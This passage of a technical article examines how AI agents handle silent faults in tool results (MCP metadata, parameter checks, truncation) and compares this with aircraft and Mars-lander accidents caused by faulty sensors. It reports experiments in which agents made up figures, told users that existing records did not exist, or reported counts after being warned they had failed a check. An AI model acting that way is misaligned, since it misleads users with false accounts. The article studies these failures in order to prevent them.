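| `weight_mg` | A switch from milligrams to micrograms |
| `null` | A missing weight, which the bare response shows as zero |
| `source` | A second tool that reads the same copy and so can't confirm the result |

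The service has to fill in these fields from what it actually did. If it copies the request into `filters_applied`, it will list `organ=liver` even though it ignored that filter. If part of the database responds too late, the total should be `null`, meaning unknown, instead of 23. None of the fields would reveal a bug in the search itself.

### What HTTP and MCP provide

The web's main protocol, HTTP, has long had standard ways to give the age of a response and to mark partial content. MCP has fewer for the results of tool calls:

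| Information | HTTP | Result of an MCP tool call |
|---|---|---|
| When the data last changed | `Last-Modified` | An optional `lastModified` annotation |
| How long the result stays fresh | `Cache-Control: max-age` | No standard field |
| Which part of the data this is | Status 206 with `Content-Range` | No standard field |
| Whether the call failed | Status codes such as 404 | `isError` |
| Which filters the service applied | No standard field | No standard field |

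In HTTP, the header `Content-Range: bytes 0-5999/9000` means the response holds the first 6,000 of 9,000 bytes. An asterisk replaces the 9,000 if the total is unknown. A service marks such a response with status 206 (Partial Content), but only when the caller has asked for part of a file. If the service cuts a search to 20 records unasked, it normally returns status 200, as it would for a complete result.

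The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), dated 28 July 2026, lets a tool return data in named fields, called structured content, and describe those fields in an output schema. The tool's author can add fields for totals, dates and filters, but the protocol doesn't require them. In the protocol's example of a weather tool, the result gives the temperature as 22.5, and the unit appears only in the schema, as "Temperature in celsius".

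MCP has an expiry field, `ttlMs`, which gives a lifetime in milliseconds. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires it for six operations, including listing a server's tools and reading its documents, but not for tool calls. The field is only a hint, because the data may change before the lifetime ends. The lifetime starts when the client (the part of the harness that connects to the server) receives the response, so a value that has already spent an hour in the server's own cache still gets its full lifetime. HTTP avoids this with its `Age` header.

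A `ttlMs` of zero means the client should treat the result as stale immediately. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the official Python toolkit sends zero unless the programmer changes it, so a zero may reflect that default rather than how fast the data changes.

MCP provides page cursors for lists of tools and documents, but not for the data inside a tool result. A tool's developer can add a cursor as an ordinary parameter. If the data changes between two pages, the combined list may contain duplicates or gaps, so each page should also include the date or version of the data.

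The standard field `resultType` is easy to misread. A finished tool call has it set to "complete", which means the server needs no further input. A call that returned only the first 20 of 30 records would also be labeled "complete".

### Rejecting unknown parameters

A service can prevent some faults by rejecting requests that contain unlisted parameters. MCP tools describe their parameters in JSON Schema, a standard format that permits unlisted parameters by default. To forbid them, the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. MCP's documentation recommends this for tools that take no parameters, but its examples of tools with parameters leave it out.

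With the setting on, software that checks requests against the schema rejects `organ=liver` before the search runs. The server can then return an error such as "Unknown parameter: organ. Accepted parameters: species, tissue, storage", and the agent can correct the name. The same check produced nearly all of SilentGuard's gains on real services, though here it is part of the tool.

Error messages differ in how much they help an agent correct a request. In the tests by Li and colleagues, all 113 rejections by Monid's software included the faulty parameter's name and its permitted values. All 14 rejections by vendors consisted only of "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which leaves an agent to guess what was wrong.

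Agents rarely recover from an unrecognised value by guessing another. In 94 runs where such a value led to an empty result, the agents tried another value only 11 times and never found one that returned records. One agent tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", and got no records each time. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. Li and colleagues recommend that services distinguish "no matches" from "this filter is not supported here".

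A machine-readable list of permitted values lets the model choose from it and lets software reject anything else. With such lists, only 3 of 395 calls contained a value that wasn't permitted.

Strict checks can't catch a valid request for the wrong thing. Anthropic's September 2025 guide, *Writing effective tools for agents*, describes how Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its web searches. Every query was valid, but the added year skewed the results. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description. The guide also recommends strict input definitions, unambiguous names such as `user_id` instead of `user`, and error messages that explain how to correct the call.

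### Cutting by whole records

Anthropic recommends handling long tool results by splitting them into pages, filtering them or truncating them, with sensible default limits. Its coding agent, Claude Code, limits tool results to 25,000 tokens by default. Anthropic also recommends that when a tool truncates a result, it include advice for the agent, such as making several narrow searches instead of one broad one.

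How a harness cuts a long reply also matters. In the earlier example, the harness kept the first 6,000 of 9,000 characters, which included all 18 frozen samples but only 2 of the 12 preserved in wax. A harness that cuts by whole records could instead keep 11 frozen samples and 7 in wax. At 300 characters each, these 18 records take up 5,400 characters and leave 600 for a note with both totals and a cursor. Twelve records are still missing, but the agent can see how many of each kind are missing, and the reply is still valid JSON.

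Sehgal and colleagues compared cutting at a fixed length with cutting by records on 864 recorded tool results. Cutting at a fixed length broke every result that exceeded the limit, while cutting by records broke none. Only 2.5% of calls were affected, so the comparison may rest on as few as about 20 long results. But the affected calls were concentrated in tools that produce lists, and half of the calls that listed processes broke. In the seven agent frameworks they examined, they found only one program that cuts output according to its structure. It handles command-line output, cuts between lines and reports the cut.

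### Whether the fields reach the model

An MCP server can send the same data as text, structured content or both. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey of source code from June 2026, found that 19 of 22 popular servers sent only text. Ten of them turned the data into prose or another display format, which can lose information. The search service Tavily, for example, returns a relevance score with each result, but its MCP server passes on only the title, address and content.

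The survey also covered 19 open-source clients:

| What the client passes to the model if a result has both forms | Clients |
|---|---|
| Only the text | 10 |
| Only the structured content | 4 |
| Both | 5 |

So ten of these clients will drop a server's totals and dates if it puts them only in the structured content, and four will if it puts them only in the text. Sending them in both forms is safest, although five clients then put all the data in the prompt twice.

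In August 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor reported, in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, that Cursor discarded results containing only structured data and gave no error. Three other clients passed the same test. Text alone is also risky. According to Datalayer's *Results*, Datalayer's tools for Jupyter, a program for running code in notebooks, used to return tables as plain text. When the columns moved, agents read the wrong one and carried on. The tools now send both text and structured data.

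Some software deliberately keeps such information from the model. HTTP MCP Server's *McpServer.Tool.CallResult* describes a separate field for timestamps and sources that never enters the model's context. A harness could still use it, for instance to reject data older than a certain age.

### Whether agents act on the fields

The evidence is strongest for showing totals. In Zhao and colleagues' flight reservation test, the newest models reliably acted on a total and a flag, but older agents often didn't.

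There is much less evidence about dates. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, included a small test in which an agent based on GPT-5.5 had to check that a report was approved for sharing and then share it. The researchers gave it a real approval left over from another task, for a different file. They varied the approval's age and whether the agent could see three fields describing it. These are the numbers of runs in which the agent wrongly acted on the old approval:

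| Age of the approval | Age fields hidden | Age fields shown |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Intermediate | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Highly stale | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Showing the fields prevented four of the ten errors with highly stale approvals. If the fields had no effect, a difference this large in their favour would still occur about 4% of the time. The test covers one model and one kind of task. It also mixes staleness with another problem, because even a fresh approval was for the wrong file. One field also contained the words `high_stale`, a much plainer warning than a date, which the agent would have to compare with the current time.

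In a far larger test by Cheng and colleagues, models were poor at deciding when to call a tool again, even with timestamps. This gives little reason to expect dates to help more. But the timestamps were on messages, not on the data, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A field that gives the age of a particular number might work better, especially with a current model. Tests of such fields appear to be rare.

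### An outline instead of the full output

To save space, some harnesses store long output in a file and give the agent an outline, from which it can choose what to read. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* measured the effect on accuracy. Agents ran a water chemistry simulator to answer 158 multiple-choice questions, such as the pH after a reaction. They received either the simulator's report, shortened if it exceeded 100,000 characters, or a table of contents with line numbers. The researchers also tried three variations on the outline. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

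| What the agent received | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The report | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| An outline | 55.5 | 58.0 |
| An outline, and an instruction to round correctly | 56.6 | 59.5 |
| An outline, and an instruction to answer from the report | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| The report if it fitted, otherwise an outline | 61.8 | 67.9 |

GPT-5.4 and two Claude models showed no clear loss. To check whether the outline caused GPT-5.2's loss, the researchers stopped that model after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions, then continued each run three times with the report and three times with the outline. It answered 71.2% correctly with the report and 61.8% with the outline, a loss of 9.4 percentage points.

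The main reason was that the agents often read a second file instead of the report. The simulator can write selected values to this file with more digits, and many agents had asked it to. With an outline, the three GPT models did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs and mostly used the second file. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read the second file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

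Both files were correct, but the agent had no indication of which to use. Telling it to answer from the report largely solved the problem, which suggests that a tool should mark its authoritative output. The table may exaggerate the benefit for GPT-5.2, because the model scored 63.3% with the plain outline in another run alongside the instruction tests.

The questions were also unusually sensitive to small differences, because the options often differed only in the last digit. Counting answers like 2.750 as correct would remove most of GPT-5.2's loss, but only about a fifth of GPT-5.1's. In some of the remaining cases, the second file contained a different quantity from the one in the question.

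### Wrong metadata and its cost

Metadata (information about the data, such as its date or source) can itself be wrong, as when the archive tool returned the false message "Searched the FULL text". An agent may therefore trust a detailed response more than it should.

Correct metadata has limits too. An expiry date is only a forecast. Merimi and colleagues point out that data can be fresh when the agent decides but out of date when it acts. Vague labels are probably not worth adding, since marking search results as unreliable had no clear effect on its own in tests by Yang and colleagues.

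Every field also takes up space in the prompt. If the extra fields add 100 tokens to each result and the agent makes 50 calls, the final prompt is 5,000 tokens longer. Because earlier results stay in the prompt, the model processes about 127,500 extra tokens over the run, although providers often charge less for repeated text. Fields that describe a whole list, such as its date and source, should therefore appear once and not in every record.

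Anthropic's guide recommends that tools return only information relevant to the task and omit technical identifiers. It suggests letting the agent choose between a concise and a detailed format. In its Slack example, the concise reply takes 72 tokens and the detailed one 206. Omitting identifiers from the concise format works well, because an agent notices when it needs one for the next call. But an agent with no reason to doubt a count has no reason to request the details, so the concise format should also include the total and the applied filters.

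## Automated control systems that acted on faulty sensors

Autopilots and landing computers can also receive silent faults, when a sensor sends a wrong reading that looks valid. The computer then acts on the reading within moments, usually before a person could question it. Investigators have traced several accidents to such readings:

| Accident | Wrong value | What the software did | Evidence against the value |
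|---|---|---|---|
| Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | An angle of attack that was too high | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | A second sensor |
| Turkish Airlines flight 1951, 2009 | A height of −8 feet | Cut engine thrust | A second radio altimeter and a pressure altimeter |
| XL Airways Germany flight 888T, 2008 | Two frozen angles of attack | Left the stall protection inactive | A third sensor, and a mismatch in the aircraft's calculated weight |
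| Schiaparelli Mars lander, 2016 | A negative altitude | Released the parachute and stopped the thrusters too early | A lander in flight can't be below ground |

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a limit, beyond which the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Aircraft measure the angle with small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow.

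### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has a program called MCAS that pushes the nose down when the angle of attack is high. Boeing says MCAS is meant to make the aircraft handle like other 737s. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time, according to a review by the US aviation regulator that the Senate Commerce Committee quotes.

In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, found that the aircraft had had similar problems on its previous flight. That crew's defect entry was incomplete, and nobody corrected the fault. On flight 610, MCAS, an automated flight control system, repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

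Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains why MCAS kept pushing the nose down. After acting once, it should have waited for the measured angle to fall below its threshold before acting again. Instead, it reset whenever the pilots adjusted the trim to bring the nose back up. Because the sensor still read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after each correction, and the pilots lost control after 24 rounds.

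Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after MCAS again acted on a false angle reading. The US investigator, the NTSB, found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. The NTSB says the Ethiopian investigators left this evidence out of their final report.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. On flight 1951, a wrong height from one of the two altimeters led to a crash near Amsterdam:

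1. The left altimeter began to give wrong readings soon after take-off from Istanbul, at about 400 feet, according to SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*.
2. During the approach to Amsterdam, its reading jumped from 1,950 feet to −8 feet, as the Dutch Safety Board reported a week after the accident.
3. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, switched to its landing mode and reduced thrust.
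4. The autopilot kept the aircraft on its descent path. As the thrust fell, this required raising the nose, so the aircraft slowed down and eventually stalled.
5. The aircraft crashed short of the runway. Nine people died and 120 were injured, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010).

The autothrottle and the autopilot each worked as designed, but their functions conflicted. In a human factors report, Dekker (2023) describes the autothrottle as landing the aircraft while the autopilot was still flying it. The crew had noticed problems with the left altimeter earlier, but no warning light or failure message indicated the fault, and no display unambiguously identified the autothrottle's landing mode.

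Besides the wrong reading, the causes listed in the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report include air traffic control, which brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, and the crew, who did not abandon the approach when they should have. Low thrust probably looked normal at first because the aircraft had to descend steeply to reach its approach path.

### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

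Albright (2016) reproduces the French investigators' findings on Flight 888T, a check flight before an Airbus A320 returned to its owner. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors, and water had entered two of the three. At about 32,000 feet the water froze, and the vanes of those two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These angles were normal for cruising, so the sensors kept returning values that had once been correct, like an old copy of a database. The monitoring software gave no warning because the vanes had frozen at about the same time and at almost the same angle.

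About 40 minutes later, the crew tested the protection that should stop the aircraft from stalling. They did the test at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus specifies 14,000. As the captain slowed the aircraft, the real angle of attack rose, but the two frozen sensors still showed a cruising angle, so the protection never activated. At 99 knots the third sensor, which was working, triggered a separate stall warning.

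The captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. But while the aircraft was slowing, the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. Ten seconds after the warning, the flight computers switched to a basic mode in which the pilots had to adjust the trim by hand. The display showed "USE MAN PITCH TRIM", but nobody reacted. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the first warning, and all seven people on board died.

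### The Schiaparelli Mars lander

In the Schiaparelli landing, a sensor that measures rotation briefly reached the highest value it could report. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* explains that this led the navigation software to misjudge the lander's orientation badly. The software then combined the wrong orientation with radar measurements to calculate altitude. In simplified form, if the radar measures a distance $r$ to the ground along its beam and the beam is tilted by an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, the altitude is

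$$h = r\cos\theta$$

If the software estimates a tilt of more than 90 degrees, the cosine is negative, and a correct distance becomes an altitude below ground.

The lander released its parachute, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the instruments meant for the ground. It was still about 3.7 km up, and it hit the surface at about 540 km/h.

### Range and rate limits

The simplest check is to reject impossible values. A range limit on Schiaparelli's calculated altitude would have caught the negative number, but Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* reports that the software had no such check. Radio altimeter readings are harder to check this way, because a reading slightly below zero can be normal on the runway. A range that allows for this might also accept −8 feet during the approach.

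A rate limit would have caught the jump from 1,950 feet to −8 on flight 1951. According to a preliminary report on the website of the UK Flight Safety Committee (2009), the crew had selected a descent of 1,400 feet per minute. At that rate, a change that large takes about 84 seconds. The limit can't be too strict, since the ground may rise or fall suddenly. The check also has to keep a record of the jump. If it compares each reading only with the one before it, it rejects the first −8 and accepts the second, because the value is no longer changing.

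Neither check would have helped on flight 888T. The frozen angles were within the normal range and their rate of change was zero.

### Voting among three sensors

Software that compares two sensors can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong. If there is a third sensor, the software can reject the one that disagrees with the other two. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (Wan, Keviczky and Verhaegen, 2016) describes this as the standard method in the aircraft industry. It works well when one sensor fails but can't handle several failing at once.

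BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's accident investigators, gives the voting rule for the Airbus A321, a longer version of the A320. The software compares each sensor's angle reading with the average of all three and rejects any sensor whose reading differs too much. As long as sensors 1 and 2 both pass, it uses only those two to control the aircraft.

Suppose that two sensors are frozen at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, as on flight 888T, and the third correctly measures 16. The average is 8 degrees:

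| Sensor | Angle | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 (frozen) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 (correct) | 16 | 8 |

The correct sensor's reading is the furthest from the average, so the software rejects it first. Taking the middle value instead wouldn't help, since that is 4.2.

The arithmetic behind voting holds only if sensors fail independently. If each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000, at least two fail together on about three flights in a million. But if careless washing disables two sensors on one flight in 10,000, joint failures become more than 30 times as common. A software error can also be the shared cause. Three copies of a program with the Mars Climate Orbiter's unit error would all give the same wrong output, so voting would not catch it.

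The BFU investigated a November 2014 incident in which two sensors on an A321 froze and the third kept working. This time the stall protection activated when it shouldn't have, because the angle at which it activates decreases as the aircraft flies faster, and during the climb that angle fell below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain stopped the descent by pulling the stick all the way back, then had to keep pulling to stay level.

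The vote also led troubleshooters to the wrong sensor at first. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the software rejected the correct sensor, and a failure message later named that sensor. Technicians on the ground first suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed. After looking at the readings, the technicians suspected that the other two sensors were frozen. The crew then switched off the data unit for one of those sensors, which disabled the protection, and landed safely.

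### Comparison with a prediction

Software can also compare a reading with a prediction from a model of the aircraft's motion. The difference is called the residual. Dividing it by its expected spread shows whether it is unusually large:

$$\text{scaled residual} = \frac{\text{measured} - \text{predicted}}{\text{expected spread}}$$

Suppose that the model predicts a height of 2,000 feet from the previous height and the rate of descent, and that correct readings typically differ from the prediction by about 50 feet. A reading of −8 feet then gives

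$$\frac{-8 - 2000}{50} \approx -40$$

Ordinary measurement noise would practically never produce a residual 40 spreads from zero. Smaller errors are harder, because the designers must choose a threshold. If the software checks ten readings a second and the noise is independent and follows a normal distribution, the choice looks like this:

| Threshold | Errors that will mostly pass | False alarms |
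|---|---|---|
| 3 spreads | Under 150 feet | 97 per hour |
| 4 spreads | Under 200 feet | 2.3 per hour |
| 5 spreads | Under 250 feet | One in about 48 hours |

Wan and colleagues combine residuals from a recent period to reduce the influence of single noisy readings. A more serious weakness is that a faulty sensor can corrupt the prediction itself. If an airspeed sensor drifts, for example, the model may treat the change as wind and adjust its next prediction to match, so the residual stays small. To counter this, they limit how strong the estimated wind can be and how fast it can change. A large fault would require a wind beyond those limits, so the residual grows. The limits don't help with faults small enough to pass as real wind.

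On flight 888T, a comparison of this kind detected the shared fault that voting missed. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. The two results disagreed, and a display showed "CHECK GW", for gross weight. The crew didn't notice the message, which in any case referred to the weight and not to the sensors.

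According to Spaceflight101, Schiaparelli's software also compared the altitude from the radar with the one from the navigation system. The two didn't match, but the software used the radar altitude anyway, because its designers believed that the lander couldn't land without radar data.

### What to do after a failed check

Detecting a fault helps little unless the system can do something safer than act on the reading. It can hold the last good value, hand control to a person or limit what the software may do, though each of these can also fail.

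Holding the last value works only for a short time. If the autothrottle on flight 1951 had kept using 1,950 feet during a descent of 1,400 feet per minute, the height it used would have been 700 feet too high after half a minute. The frozen sensors on flight 888T in effect held their last readings for 40 minutes, which shows the danger of holding a value too long.

Handing control to a person works only if they understand what has failed and have time to respond. When Boeing designed MCAS, it followed guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. On flight 888T, the captain had to take over the trim seconds after a stall warning. The handover also failed on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the flight computers switched to a mode without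 full stall protection after the airspeed readings disagreed. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (2018) argues that the pilot raised the nose sharply because he believed the protection was still active. That is an inference about his state of mind, but it fits his actions. The A321 crew had far more time, and flew level for almost an hour while technicians helped them find the fault.

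Boeing's redesigned software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. According to Boeing's *737 Updates*, MCAS also activates only once and never overrides the pilots' ability to control the aircraft. A sensor fault may now leave MCAS unavailable when the angle of attack really is too high. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) considers such missed activations a fundamental problem if the purpose of MCAS is to prevent stalls. Leeham News considers them less of a problem because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Schiaparelli, by contrast, couldn't land without some estimate of its altitude, so simply switching off the faulty calculation would not have saved it.

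### Comparison with AI agents

Some of these methods suit AI agents better than others:

| | Control system | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Three sensors measure the same angle | Two tools with separate data return the same count |
| Cross-checks | Two computers calculate the aircraft's weight differently | Related counts should add up |
| Limited authority | MCAS can activate only once | The agent can't spend more than a fixed amount |
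| Model for predictions | The laws of motion predict the next height | Usually none for a fact the agent is looking up |
| Failure rates | Engineers can study many flights with the same sensor | The rate varies with the tool and the wording of the query |
| Sources | Engineers choose the sensors in advance | The agent chooses tools and writes queries as it works |

Redundancy can help agents too, but their redundant sources can also fail from a shared cause. Aircraft engineers can inspect the sensors and work out that one careless wash could affect all of them, but an agent often can't see whether two services read the same database.

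Cross-checks also apply to AI agents, but agents can ignore them, just as the crew of flight 888T missed the weight message. In experiments by Dip and colleagues, agents often reported a count even after a warning that it had failed a check.

Limited authority may be the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on detecting the fault. In the earlier example, the agent orders 120 test kits for $4,800 instead of 30 for $1,200. If orders above $2,000 need approval, the harness stops the wrong order even though nobody has questioned the count. The limit wouldn't stop the agent from putting the wrong count in a report.

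Agents usually can't predict what a tool should return. An aircraft can't descend 2,000 feet in an instant, but an agent has no comparable physical limit for the number of liver samples an institute should have. Without a predicted value and an expected spread, it can't calculate a residual. An agent that monitors the same figure over time can instead base its prediction on earlier values. If the catalogue held 29 samples yesterday and 30 today, a count of 120 tomorrow would justify another check.

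Failure rates are also harder to establish for an agent's tools. BFU collected data from airlines on how often individual sensors had frozen, to help estimate the chance of a similar incident. A search tool has no single failure rate, because its errors depend on the query. Engineers can also set a limit such as 5.5 degrees because they know which two sensors the software will compare, whereas an agent may be using a tool for the first time.

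Unlike an aircraft in flight or Schiaparelli during its descent, an agent can usually wait. It can postpone an order while it looks for another source or asks the user. If it asks, the agent still has to tell the user what to check. "Please confirm the order" is little better than "CHECK GW". A message that gives the query, the count and the reason for doubt lets the user look in the right place.
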